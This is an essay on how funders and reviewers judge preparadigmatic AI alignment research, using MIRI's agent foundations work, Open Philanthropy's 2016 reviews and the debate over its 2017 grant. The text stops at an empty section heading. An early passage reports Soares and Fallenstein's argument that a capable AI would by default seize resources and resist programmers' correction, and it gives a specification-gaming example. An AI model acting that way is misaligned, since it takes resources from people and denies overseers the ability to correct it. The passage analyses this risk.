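# Expert review of preparadigmatic alignment research and the problem of who can judge it

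## What preparadigmatic alignment research is, and who funds and reviews it

AI alignment is the problem of making advanced AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend for them. Some alignment research is preparadigmatic, meaning its researchers have not yet agreed on which problems matter, which methods work or what success would look like. Private philanthropy pays for much of this work. A funder's staff often cannot tell from reading a paper whether it deserves funding, so they ask technical researchers to review it, but those researchers have a similar difficulty judging it.

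### The alignment problem

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They argue that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a very capable system would by default have a reason to take resources that people are using and to resist programmers who try to correct it. Stating the right goal is hard too. A system told to cure cancer might steal equipment and kidnap test subjects because the people who set the task assumed it would know not to. Automated search also finds solutions that nobody had in mind. Bird and Layzell (2002) reported that a genetic algorithm meant to design an oscillator instead used a circuit board's tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. This was harmless, but Soares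 and Fallenstein worry about the same tendency in a system that can plan better than its operators.

### What "preparadigmatic" means

The word "preparadigmatic" goes back to Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he used "paradigm" for a past achievement striking enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks* was one. Before Newton, some writers thought light was particles coming off bodies, others a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others an interaction between that medium and something the eye sends out. Each writer felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and could choose fairly freely which experiments to build on, because there was no standard set of methods or phenomena that everyone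 had to address. Research on electricity before Benjamin Franklin was similar. One group treated attraction as the basic effect and put off studying conduction for as long as it could, while another started from conduction and then had trouble with attraction and repulsion.

Paradigms matter to funders mainly because they help experts judge research. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm suggests new puzzles and ways to solve them, and is also the standard against which scientists measure a proposed solution. Without one, a reviewer and an author may have no shared standard. Kuhn did not intend "preparadigmatic" as an insult. He insisted that the early writers on optics were scientists, and that Newton drew on concepts and techniques from all their schools. A funder can therefore infer very little about the quality of a particular project from the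 fact that its field is preparadigmatic, except that there will probably be no expert consensus to rely on when judging it.

Alignment researchers use "preparadigmatic" more loosely than Kuhn did. A participant in *Conversation about paradigms, intellectual progress* remarks that most people who call alignment preparadigmatic seem not to have read Kuhn, and that they may not mean the same thing by the term. *Pre-paradigmatic*, by Dovetail, a group that works on the theory of agents, defines a preparadigmatic field as one that lacks agreed concepts, theories and methods but has an agreed cluster of problems. *Disagreements about Alignment* suggests that researchers may not agree even on which lines of research could work on very advanced systems. The difference matters in practice because, if Dovetail is right, a reviewer can at least ask whether a paper bears on one of the agreed problems.

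The label also fits some alignment work much better than other work. The consultancy Arb Research estimated in the 2025 edition of its yearly survey of technical AI safety that more than 500 full-time staff, mostly inside AI companies, work on what it calls iterative alignment. They adjust existing models until the output improves, and they can measure whether it has. Some other areas are hard to review, and agent foundations is the best known of them.

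### Agent foundations, by way of a digit of pi

Agent foundations is a mathematical research programme on how an ideal agent should reason and decide. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California where Soares and Fallenstein worked, developed it as groundwork for aligning advanced AI. MIRI called the central part highly reliable agent design (HRAD). Soares and Fallenstein list four topics in HRAD: how an agent can model a world that contains the agent, how it should choose between actions, how it can reason about agents more intelligent than itself, and how it should reason under logical uncertainty.

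Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but would take too much computation to work out. For example, the definition of pi determines its 10^100th digit, but no computer could calculate that far. Since there are ten possible digits and no known reason to favour any of them, a sensible reasoner would give a probability of about 1/10 to the claim that the digit is a 7.

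Classical probability theory rules this out, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit really is a 7. In logic, any statement implies a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. The claim about the digit must then be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, which means its probability is 1. If the digit is something else, the same argument applies to the denial of the claim, and the claim's probability is 0. The theory works well for a coin that nobody has looked at yet, because looking adds information, but it cannot describe a reasoner who has all the information and has not finished thinking. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a real agent is in that position almost constantly, whenever it considers what a plan will lead to or what a program will do.

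*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contains the best-known result on the problem and illustrates what this research produces. Its core is the definition of a "logical inductor". The definition treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market with a share for every mathematical statement, where a share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably fast (in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits from those prices while risking only a limited loss. For example, if the market kept charging 50 cents for shares in "this digit of pi is a 7", digit after digit, a trader could keep selling them and get steadily richer, since only about a tenth would pay out. Prices that can't be exploited in this way have to settle near 10 cents.

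The second product is an existence proof, since a definition is of little use if nothing satisfies it. Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that meets the criterion, and prove that many other attractive properties follow from the criterion. Research of this kind also yields impossibility results. Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no computable procedure can even approximate an earlier method, proposed by Hutter and colleagues, for assigning probabilities to logical statements. The work does not yield a usable program. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it wastes computing resources and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run.

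*Logical Induction* also acknowledges that nobody knows what would count as a satisfactory solution to logical uncertainty. Researchers instead list properties that a good reasoner intuitively ought to have, then look for patterns and conflicts among them. Kuhn set mathematics apart as a field whose first firm paradigms date from prehistory, and any competent logician can check the paper's proofs by standards that are centuries old. The work is preparadigmatic because no such standards exist for judging whether these are the right properties to want, or whether having them would make an AI system any safer.

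*Technical quality* is whether a result is correct, new and hard to obtain, by the standards of an existing discipline. *Relevance* is whether the result, if correct, would help make advanced AI safe. A paper can do very well on one and badly on the other.

Experiments on present systems do not settle the second question. Soares and Fallenstein explain their aim with an analogy to computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. Nobody can build that player, because the tree is far too large, but programmers needed the idea of the tree before they could say why any practical shortcut should work. MIRI hoped to supply similar ideas for general intelligence. Soares and Fallenstein say that showing why a practical system solves the abstract problem has to wait until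 smarter-than-human systems are being developed. If today's models work well without the theory, its defenders can reply that it was meant for later ones. If the theory proved useful on today's models, that would be encouraging but would not show that it carries over to later ones. The argument is coherent, but it means that almost no evidence a funder could collect now would count against the programme. Soares and Fallenstein accept that early work may turn out to be irrelevant, but they consider making no preparations the larger risk.

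### MIRI and Open Philanthropy

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. MIRI (2025) describes technical research as its main focus from 2000 until about 2022. Open Philanthropy, in explaining its 2016 grant to MIRI, says this focus began in 2013, when the organisation took its present name, and that it had spent several earlier years mainly writing about AI risk and running conferences. MIRI stood outside mainstream academia, and in 2016 it was running on about $2 million a year.

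MIRI announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that public communication and policy were its new priority, because it had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time. MIRI (2024) then reported that its Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June to continue as independent researchers. Arb Research still counted the research programme among the active lines of work in 2025.

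Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017) and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By then, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give more than $4 billion to causes ranging from malaria vaccines to farm animal welfare.

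Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses from public information, puts its AI safety grants in 2025 at about $400 million, with Longview Philanthropy next at $60 million. That is roughly 70 per cent of the giving in the digest's table, although the table may count some money twice. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice for a fellowship with the funder's technical team, puts that team's grants alone at more than $150 million for the year. When one organisation controls this much of the money, it is hard for anyone else to make up for its mistakes in judging a research programme.

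### How a private funder reviews research

A journal editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists in the same field and asks whether it is correct, new and of interest to their colleagues. A government science agency typically gathers a panel of scientists to score proposals against one another. Both rely on the shared standard that a paradigm supplies. Referees often disagree about a paper but have much the same idea of what makes a paper good.

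A private funder, by contrast, must decide whether its money would do more good here than anywhere else. Coefficient Giving compares whole causes by their importance, how little money they already attract and how far extra money would help. For individual grants in a field like lead poisoning, it can track measurable results, though it still relies on the judgement of its programme officers. Where the aim is to lower the chance of a global catastrophe, it finds formal calculations less informative and relies on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that Coefficient Giving usually finds grants through its own research rather than by waiting for proposals. Reviewers advise such a funder, but it can overrule them. It can therefore fund work that no established discipline would claim, but this also leaves the decisions to a handful of people.

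Three kinds of people take part. A programme officer works for the funder, investigating possible grants and recommending for or against them. According to MATS, the junior version of the job includes writing up investigations, interviewing outside experts, drafting calls for proposals and pitching neglected projects to researchers who might take them on. A technical adviser is a researcher who regularly advises the funder and knows its aims. An external reviewer is a specialist, usually an academic, whom the funder commissions to report on particular papers.

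When Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's HRAD work in 2016, it asked its technical advisers to assess both how relevant the topics were to AI risk and how much progress MIRI had made on them. The academics' reports were meant to help assess only the progress. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, particularly its relevance.

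### Why relevance divides the experts

It makes sense not to ask outside academics to judge relevance, but the question is no easier for insiders. To say whether a result would help make advanced AI safe, a reviewer needs a view on how hard alignment will be and what advanced AI will look like.

Two reviewers could agree that the theorems in *Logical Induction* are correct, new and difficult, and still disagree about whether the paper matters for safety. More time with the proofs would not settle this, because the reviewers disagree about how advanced AI will develop. One expects it to grow out of present machine learning, with faults that show up early and that engineers can fix as they go, and so considers the paper an attractive piece of logic with little bearing on safety. The other expects that a serious fault in a sufficiently capable system will leave no second chance, so people have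 to understand such systems before they build them. This reviewer thinks the paper is among the few serious attempts to start.

Arb Research tags each line of alignment work with the case it is aimed at. Iterative alignment is tagged "average", and its assumptions include that progress will be generally smooth and that a model will find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt. Agent foundations is tagged "worst-case", and many other agendas are tagged "pessimistic", which falls between the two. The tags are rough, since the compilers are not specialists in most of these areas and spent about two hours on each entry, but they make it hard to believe that the field agrees on how difficult its problem is. MIRI has long been near the pessimistic end, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy remarked on the unusually high probability MIRI gave to catastrophic accidents.

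People disagree just as much about what form future AI will take. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that the problems they studied would arise for almost any sufficiently advanced system, whether it arrived in ten years or in a hundred. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought the work especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, produced transformative AI within 20 years. A referee could check every proof without learning which view is right, because neither is a claim about the mathematics.

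## Deciding whether a panel of experts can judge the work at all

Before a funder looks for reviewers, it has to decide whether anyone is qualified to review the work. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant of $3.75 million to MIRI prompted an argument about this on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good with limited resources. The grant rested largely on one anonymous reviewer's high opinion of *Logical Induction*.

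### The argument over the 2017 grant

The critic, a philosopher of science who posted as Dunja, was very probably Dunja Šešelja. Dunja mentioned having argued, with a co-author, that scientists had been wrong to dismiss continental drift, and Šešelja and Weber published on that subject in 2012. In *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*, Dunja accepted for the sake of argument that AI safety deserved funding, but pointed out that an important topic can still attract poor projects. Someone has to check that a project's methods suit its aims, and a single reviewer may be biased or have a blind spot.

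In the replies, Dunja described an alternative in which Open Philanthropy would publish a call listing the questions it wanted answered, and a panel of experts would compare the proposals and applicants. The funder would set milestones for renewing a grant and might split the money between two groups. Dunja estimated that €1.5 million usually pays for a team of five for five years. Without checks like these, the process looked to Dunja like a "buddy system", in which a funder pays people it already trusts.

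Ben Pace, posting as Benito, replied with a guess at how a senior Open Philanthropy staff member would see it. The funder would certainly have wanted a panel for a mainstream topic, such as getting a system to transfer what it learned from one racing game to another, but here it was trying to build a new field. Most people would call machine learning researchers the experts, and Pace thought they were much better at judging whether machine learning research is practical in the near term than at forecasting artificial general intelligence. There was no relevant class of experts on that subject. Pace agreed that a list of precise questions would be excellent, but said nobody had managed to write one, despite a lot of effort by MIRI.

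This argument doesn't support everything Pace concluded from it. Even if nobody can forecast advanced AI, plenty of people can tell whether a theorem about logical uncertainty is correct and new. Open Philanthropy had also acted as if experts existed. In 2016 it found MIRI's work "especially difficult to evaluate" but had it reviewed anyway, and in 2017 it again relied on a reviewer, who could not have been competent if nobody is competent to judge the work.

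Dunja proposed that the panel judge how well MIRI's methods served goals the funder had set in advance, and noted that specialists in decision theory and machine learning could check those methods. They could check them as decision theory and machine learning, but the funder's goal was safer AI, and nobody agreed on whether this kind of mathematics leads there.

Pace also disliked the open call because, if a funder announces a large fund for alignment, existing teams will explain why their current work already qualifies and start using the funder's vocabulary. This seems right, but it is an objection to advertising the money. A funder can find its grantees privately and still send their work to a panel.

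Publication counts should be the easiest thing for an outsider to check, but sorting out MIRI's took a long exchange that left nobody better able to say whether its work would make AI safer. Dunja first wrote that MIRI had published no journal articles or prestigious conference papers since 2015, then corrected this to acknowledge five conference papers from 2016. A commenter named Gregory, who had donated to MIRI and benefited from Open Philanthropy's funding, replied that conferences matter more than journals in computer science. Gregory roughly estimated that MIRI's peer-reviewed output was about level with that of Norwegian computer scientists, at half a paper to one paper per person per year. Dunja still thought this was thin for a group with so much money.

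### Judging promise before truth

Dunja suspected that people give up on standards too early because they confuse how well the evidence supports an idea with how promising the idea is. Philosophers of science call the second pursuit-worthiness, or whether an idea deserves further work.

In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished a "context of acceptance", in which scientists choose which theory to treat as true, from a "context of pursuit", in which they choose what to work on. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, explains why science needs both. A new theory has usually been tested less than its established rival, so if scientists worked only on the best-supported theory, they would never gather the evidence a new one needs to compete. When Barry Marshall and Robert Warren proposed that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, most research at the time favoured the rival theory that acid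 causes them. It was reasonable to doubt the new theory and still pay for experiments to test it.

Laudan thought scientists should pursue whichever research tradition is solving problems fastest. This is not much help with a new idea, which has no record yet. The speed also depends on how many people are working on the tradition. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) gives the example of general relativity, which stagnated from about 1925 to 1955, when few physicists worked on it, and then revived. Slow progress by a group as small as MIRI is similarly weak evidence that its ideas are bad.

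Šešelja and Straßer offered a different test in 2014. They compare a young theory to a sketch for a landscape painting, which cannot compete with finished paintings but may already show that it could become a better one. In Fischer's account, they ask whether the theory could become consistent, whether its claims fit together and connect with other knowledge, and whether it could explain things its rivals cannot easily explain. They also look for "programmatic character", meaning a framework that lets people keep working on the theory's problems systematically.

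Economic accounts put the decision as a subtraction. Fischer writes the pursuit-worthiness of a research project R as

PW(R) = EEG(R) − C(R),

where C is the cost and EEG is the expected epistemic gain: the value to knowledge of each possible outcome, multiplied by its probability and added up. Fischer doubts that anyone can put exact numbers into this, especially for foundational research, but it helps to show where reviewers of alignment work part ways. Suppose a funder counts gains in safety instead of knowledge. Two reviewers agree that a project costs 1 unit and would be worth 100 if it turned out to be relevant. One puts the chance of relevance at 10 per cent, so the project comes out at 10 − 1 = 9. The other puts it at 0.1 per cent, and gets 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. The two would therefore give opposite advice.

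Replacing knowledge with safety in that example changes what is being judged, because Fischer mostly sets aside the practical benefits of research and asks what would advance knowledge. The criteria in this literature could therefore show that agent foundations is worth pursuing as mathematics or philosophy, but a funder trying to prevent a catastrophe also needs to know whether it is worth pursuing for that purpose. Dunja was right that people can judge whether an idea is promising before they know whether it is true, but the philosophers' criteria cover only part of what Open Philanthropy was paying for.

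### The example of continental drift

Dunja's example was Alfred Wegener, who proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single land mass and since drifted apart. He could not explain what moved them. He considered the pull of the sun and moon but realised it was too weak. NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* quotes his admission in the last revision of his book, in 1929: "The Newton of drift theory has not yet appeared."

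A geologist in the 1920s therefore had good grounds for not accepting the theory, but that did not settle whether to work on it. As Fischer summarises Šešelja and Weber's analysis, one claim promised to explain both why distant continents have similar fossils and why their coastlines match, and it connected geology with physics and seismology. Contemporaries could see this without knowing what moved the continents. Dunja thought Wegener was partly to blame, because he was far too confident that the theory was already acceptable. Critics rejected that claim and overlooked the case for further research.

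The example also counts against panels. The criteria were available and many experts still got it wrong, so a funder that asked a panel of leading geologists in 1925 might well have turned Wegener down. It might have done better with a panel drawn from several fields. According to NASA Earth Observatory, Wegener's final revision included testimonials from scientists who said continental drift resolved difficulties in their own disciplines. The funder would also have had to ask the panelists whether drift deserved more work, not whether they believed it.

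People also picked this case knowing how it ended. Some ideas that do well on the same criteria have so far led nowhere. Many particle physicists held that a good theory should not need finely tuned numbers to match observation, a principle called naturalness. Supersymmetry, a proposed extension of the standard theory of particles, would remove the need for some of that tuning. Physicists took the close fit between the principle and the theory as a reason to pursue supersymmetry, but experiments have persistently failed to confirm it. Fischer reports that critics suspect the two ideas were merely supporting each other, and concludes that we cannot determine whether they were from coherence alone. This does not prove that the pursuit was a mistake, since a reasonable bet can fail, but a funder should not treat a high score for coherence as a forecast of success.

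### Which criteria carry over to agent foundations

Agent foundations does fairly well on coherence. Its topics are closely connected. For example, an agent choosing between actions has to reason about what its own program will do, which involves logical uncertainty. A logician can check whether a set of proposed requirements is consistent, and impossibility results like Sawin and Demski's show that such checks can count against an idea. But supersymmetry is a warning against relying on coherence alone. The problems may fit together because the same small group chose all of them, and a panel of logicians could not easily tell whether that is the reason.

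*Logical Induction* also builds on established mathematics, including logic, probability theory and the theory of computation. This made existing tools available for the work, and specialists in those subjects can follow the argument. Duerr and Fischer treat such links as making an idea easier to pursue. The paper also has explicit standards. Its definition of a logical inductor specifies exactly what an algorithm must do to qualify, so a reviewer can check whether the construction meets it, but not whether this was the right thing to require of a reasoner.

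The criterion that is hard to meet is a programme of next steps. Dunja thought that if the field was so unformed that nobody could say what to do next, it was unclear why anyone should fund it. This is a fair challenge, and agent foundations can partly answer it. There is plenty of mathematics to do, and the obvious next step after *Logical Induction* is to look for a method that wastes less computing power. But the field lacks a set of steps from the mathematics to a safe system, since Soares and Fallenstein expected that connection to wait until smarter-than-human systems were in development.

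Wegener lacked a mechanism for continental drift, but geologists could check his claim by comparing rocks and fossils on two continents. Fischer argues that a theory's promise depends heavily on whether anyone can test it. Fischer's example is physicists who want to reach the energies at which the standard theory of particles must fail because it leaves out gravity. With present technology, they would need a collider about a tenth as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Agent foundations scores badly on this criterion because researchers have nothing like Wegener's rocks and fossils with which to check the claim that it improves safety.

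Milestones have a similar limit. The philosopher Jamie Shaw, whose work Fischer discusses, looked at studies comparing reviewers' scores with how the research turned out, and concluded that reviewers can predict success to some degree over less than five years, but not longer. The studies judged success by things like citations, which are a poor measure of safety. Even so, they suggest that Dunja's panel could have set sensible five-year milestones for the mathematics, but that nobody should have expected it to foresee how the mathematics would eventually be used.

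### Kuhn on shared values

Dunja asked whether Pace meant that a preparadigmatic field has no standards at all, and correctly added that not even Kuhn would agree with that. Pace had claimed something narrower, but other people do use the word "preparadigmatic" as an excuse.

The misreading comes from Kuhn's idea of incommensurability. He argued that rival paradigms have no common measure because their supporters disagree about which problems matter and what counts as solving them, and may use the same words with different meanings. He took the term from geometry, where the side and the diagonal of a square have no common unit but anyone can see that the diagonal is longer. Scientists on opposite sides of a dispute can likewise compare theories, but they have no neutral procedure that forces them to agree.

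In his later work, Kuhn thought that scientists in different paradigms share the values of accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, but interpret and weigh them differently. Duerr and Fischer give the example of Einstein and Bohr, who agreed that quantum mechanics made accurate predictions. Both also accepted consistency as a standard, but Einstein objected that the theory was inconsistent with the rest of physics and internally incoherent, and Bohr denied both charges.

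In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn wrote that scientists who take up a new paradigm early often do so against the evidence and can only decide on faith. Duerr and Fischer criticise him for not making clear how such a choice could be rational. They argue that evaluators can defend how they weigh scientific values by checking it against past cases they consider good science, though well-informed evaluators may still disagree. On either view, a funder can require reviewers to name their standards and explain how the work measures up against them, but cannot expect them to reach the same verdict. A split panel does not mean that its members were incompetent.

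### Why some alignment researchers distrust consensus

Some alignment researchers object to outside judgement for a different reason. In a discussion of whether governments should fund alignment, John Wentworth argued that the median researcher in a field, not the best one, determines which work becomes popular. He gave the example of psychology, where the best researchers knew enough statistics to recognise bad studies but the typical researcher did not, and many famous findings later failed to replicate. An official who deferred to the field's consensus would have been relying on people who could not tell good studies from bad ones.

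Wentworth expected a flood of government money to draw people with loosely related projects into alignment. They would soon make up most of the field, and then their standards would decide who got the next grants. Good researchers might still find funding, but newcomers and funders would struggle to identify them. Cancer research survives a lot of useless work because clinical trials eventually show which treatments help, but alignment has no such test.

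Other participants were not convinced. One pointed out that machine learning makes progress despite being a huge field with a lot of public money. Another credited France's strength in pure mathematics to its many permanent, publicly paid research posts. But machine learning researchers can run their systems and mathematicians can check proofs, and alignment has no equivalent. As a third participant remarked, an alignment paper can contain valid mathematics that has nothing to do with reality. A better reply was to ask why private funders should be any better at telling good work from bad. Wentworth answered that they had understood the problem well enough to take it seriously before it was respectable. But someone who had talked to funders said that most rely on fairly superficial signs and rarely look into technical details.

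Wentworth's argument is a good reason not to judge alignment research by its popularity or to pick reviewers at random from a large field. It is much weaker against a panel that a funder chooses carefully, because the funder can look for, for example, the psychologists who understand statistics. The argument also applies to insiders, because the alignment community has its own median researcher, whose opinion affects which work becomes popular.

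Rejecting every outside standard also makes it harder to turn away cranks. Dunja warned that if "preparadigmatic" excuses a project from assessment, cranks will start to describe their own work that way. A funder that accepts the excuse from MIRI needs some way to reject it when a crank offers it. The funder may be right to say "We know these people and they think carefully," but a funder misled by a charming crank would say the same.

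### Who can judge what

Dunja and Pace were each right about different questions. A funder can get further by splitting "is this research good?" into parts and asking, for each one, who could know the answer. For agent foundations, the evidence supports roughly this division:

| Question | Who can judge it now |
|---|---|
| Are the results correct, new and hard to obtain? | External reviewers from logic, probability theory or theoretical computer science |
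| Are the definitions consistent, and does the work make good use of existing mathematics? | The same external reviewers |
| Could another competent researcher pick up the next steps? | External reviewers, if they see the research agenda as well as the papers |
| Does a result address the problem that the programme set out to solve, or an easier one nearby? | Technical advisers and community researchers |
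| What would have to be true of advanced AI for the result to matter? | Technical advisers and community researchers, preferably including some who doubt the programme |
| Will advanced AI actually be like that? | Nobody yet, though some guesses are better informed than others |
| Would a system with these properties be any safer? | Nobody yet |

Duerr and Fischer want an evaluator to have up-to-date knowledge and to be neutral about both personal interests and theories. A funder can usually find people who come close in a large field, but in one as small as agent foundations, most people who know what a result is for have helped develop the programme, competed with it for money or publicly rejected it. The funder may therefore have to consult one person for their knowledge and another for a neutral judgement.

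A panel can offer only opinions on the last two rows, and adding members does not turn those opinions into expertise. The funder has to make its own bet on those questions and say openly that it is a bet. It should be especially careful not to treat a good report on the mathematics as an answer to them.

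## Choosing the questions and the work to put before reviewers

Open Philanthropy divided its 2016 review of MIRI along much the same lines. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, reprints the email in which Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, explained the plan to MIRI. External reviewers would assess how reasonable the arguments were and how new, hard to obtain and significant the results were. Beckstead defined a significant result as one that improved understanding of reasoning under "deductive limitations", the situation that gives rise to logical uncertainty, regardless of its relevance to AI risk.

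The technical advisers would estimate progress on MIRI's agenda, regardless of what they thought of the agenda. They would separately estimate how much it would help with AI risk to have more results of this kind.

### The two questionnaires

Each group had its own form, and Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains both, with the answers. After a summary of the paper, the main questions were roughly these:

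| Reviewer | Question | What an answer can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| External | Who else works on similar questions, or could? | Whether the grant would duplicate other work |
| External | If the conclusions are correct, what do they add? | Novelty, even if the reviewer has not checked every proof |
| External | Does the argument hold up, and does it build on the right earlier work? | Errors and reinvention |
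| External | How hard would it be for someone else to derive results like these? | Something about the researchers' skill |
| External | How much do the results tell us about good reasoning under deductive limitations, and could they lead to more? | Whether a specialist with no stake in AI safety finds the work valuable |
| External | Could others understand the paper and build on it? | Whether the ideas can spread beyond the group |
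| Adviser | Which obstacle to safe AI does MIRI hope to overcome? | Whether the adviser understands the case for the work |
| Adviser | Is that obstacle real and important? | The adviser's view of relevance |
| Adviser | If it is real, how much do these results help? | Progress, even in the eyes of someone who doubts the premise |
| Adviser | Would another approach, or other people, do better? | What else the money could buy |
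| Adviser | How might the work turn out to be relevant to future systems, or irrelevant? | The assumptions about AI behind the verdict |
| Adviser | How promising is it compared with other approaches to safe AI? | A rating that the funder can compare across grants |

The advisers' form marked significance as the most important part and made comments on technical quality optional.

Asking how much the results would help if the obstacle were real was especially useful. One adviser doubted that the problem in a paper on self-trusting proof systems would trouble practical AI, but still called the paper a meaningful step forward for anyone who thought it would. A single overall score would have hidden that praise behind the adviser's doubt about the premise. Asking what would make the work relevant or irrelevant was also useful. Another adviser answered that the same paper would matter if future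 systems reasoned mostly by proving theorems, but not if they relied on rules of thumb. A funder can use that answer to judge the paper's relevance based on its own view of future AI.

Other questions worked less well because advisers had to reconstruct MIRI's reasons for doing the work, which the papers often did not give. One adviser left the question blank for a paper called *Inductive Coherence*, saying that an answer would take a fair amount of extrapolation. Another openly speculated that MIRI expected self-modifying systems to rewrite themselves to fit a theory of ideal reasoning. Soares, who was MIRI's executive director, replied that this was plausible but not high on the list of concerns. He said the main reason was that people would need a principled understanding of how an advanced system reasons before they could make it safe. MIRI could have explained this to the advisers beforehand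 in half a page.

The phrase "deductive limitations" also misled both external reviewers of *Inductive Coherence*, who took it to mean the practical problem of making decisions with limited computing time. One objected that the paper's algorithm takes double-exponential time. If that means 2^(2^n) steps, the algorithm needs about four billion steps at n = 5 and the square of that at n = 6. Soares answered that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. The existing ideal methods cannot run on any computer, however fast, so even a hopelessly slow method is progress. The brief could have specified in a sentence which kind of progress to assess. That would not have addressed every objection, since the same reviewer also saw no reason to think the paper's requirements were the right ones, which is a concern for pure theory too.

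### The five results

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent work and ended up with five items. The first is about reflection, meaning a system's reasoning about its own reasoning, and the other four are about logical uncertainty.

1. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Fallenstein and Kumar. Gödel showed that a consistent logical system of any real strength cannot prove its own consistency, which is awkward for a program that wants proof that its next version is trustworthy. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software for HOL, a logic that proof-checking programs use, in which a system can start with any chosen number of levels of trust and use up one at each upgrade.
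2. *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Kosoy that proposes a "Bayesian notion of approximation algorithms".
3. *Inductive Coherence*, by Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares. It contains a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements while respecting the logical relations between them. For example, if two claims exclude each other, their probabilities should add up to no more than 1, even before anyone knows which is true.
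4. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor. It is about learning from patterns when the right answers arrive later and later, as they would for a forecaster predicting the output of ever longer computations.
5. Logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. It combines the aims of the third and fourth papers.

Open Philanthropy limited the choice to work from the previous 18 months and asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know whether one more hire would contribute anything. This helped with one of the decisions it faced, whether to make a larger grant that would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It was much less useful for judging whether agent foundations was a good programme, because a reviewer would want to see the best work for that, regardless of who did it or when.

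Excluding older work also helped avoid papers that MIRI had written with Paul Christiano, one of the technical advisers. The rule prevented a conflict of interest, but it may have removed good papers that other reviewers could have judged.

No outside specialist reviewed Result 5 for the 2016 decision, because there was no paper to send out and MIRI asked for confidentiality while Open Philanthropy was commissioning the reports. MIRI instead presented the result in person to Christiano and Dewey, who both wrote reviews. MIRI thought the result more impressive than its older work, and it was later the basis for the 2017 grant. The paper was about to appear when Soares published the comments in September 2016, so Open Philanthropy might have been able to get outside opinions by waiting a little.

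### The dispute over what to send

Soares thought the list misrepresented MIRI's work. *Inductive Coherence* and the paper on delayed answers were not very compelling separately, and MIRI counted them as one result: the surprising finding that the simplest ways to respect logic and the simplest ways to learn from patterns did not fit together. Attempts to work around this problem led to logical induction.

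MIRI's own top five also included *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, which concerns agents that have to predict one another. An agent can learn what another will do only if it initially gives some probability, a "grain of truth", to the other's actual strategy, and it is hard to find a large class of agents that all do this. Soares expected external reviewers to like this paper better than the HOL paper or *Optimal Predictors*.

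Open Philanthropy did not review the grain of truth paper. Its list still had five items only because it had split one of MIRI's entries in two. Soares later said that the paper had not met some other criteria, but he did not say which. The rule about Christiano is a likely explanation, since he had co-written a 2015 paper on reflective oracles, a tool that the grain of truth work relied on.

Gregory Lewis, who had been disappointed with MIRI's output for years, was not persuaded. In an online exchange after the grant, Lewis pointed out that people doubted the technical quality of MIRI's work and that Open Philanthropy had plainly commissioned the reviews to check it. Lewis argued that MIRI should have sent its best papers "by academic lights", whatever the constraints, and thought it more likely that MIRI was doing weak research than that so many reviewers had misunderstood it.

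Soares replied that there was little to choose from, because MIRI had put out only ten papers on its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. But he accepted that the grain of truth paper and one by Andrew Critch would have been better than the pair chosen for impressing reviewers. Critch's paper shows how two different programs can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma without either being open to exploitation.

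Soares attributed the rest to a misunderstanding. Beckstead had been warned that these papers were poor evidence about MIRI's technical output. Soares believed that Beckstead's team thought the warning applied only to the external reviews, and so gave a lot of weight to the advisers' reviews of the same papers.

Lewis was right about the selection. If a funder wants to know whether a group can do good mathematics, it should see the mathematics that other people can most easily recognise as good. But the process was also partly at fault. Beckstead had invited MIRI to say if the exercise seemed like a waste of time, which is more than most funders do, but the email went out when the papers were nearly on their way to reviewers, and that was late to be discussing what counted as a result.

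### What a review of single papers misses

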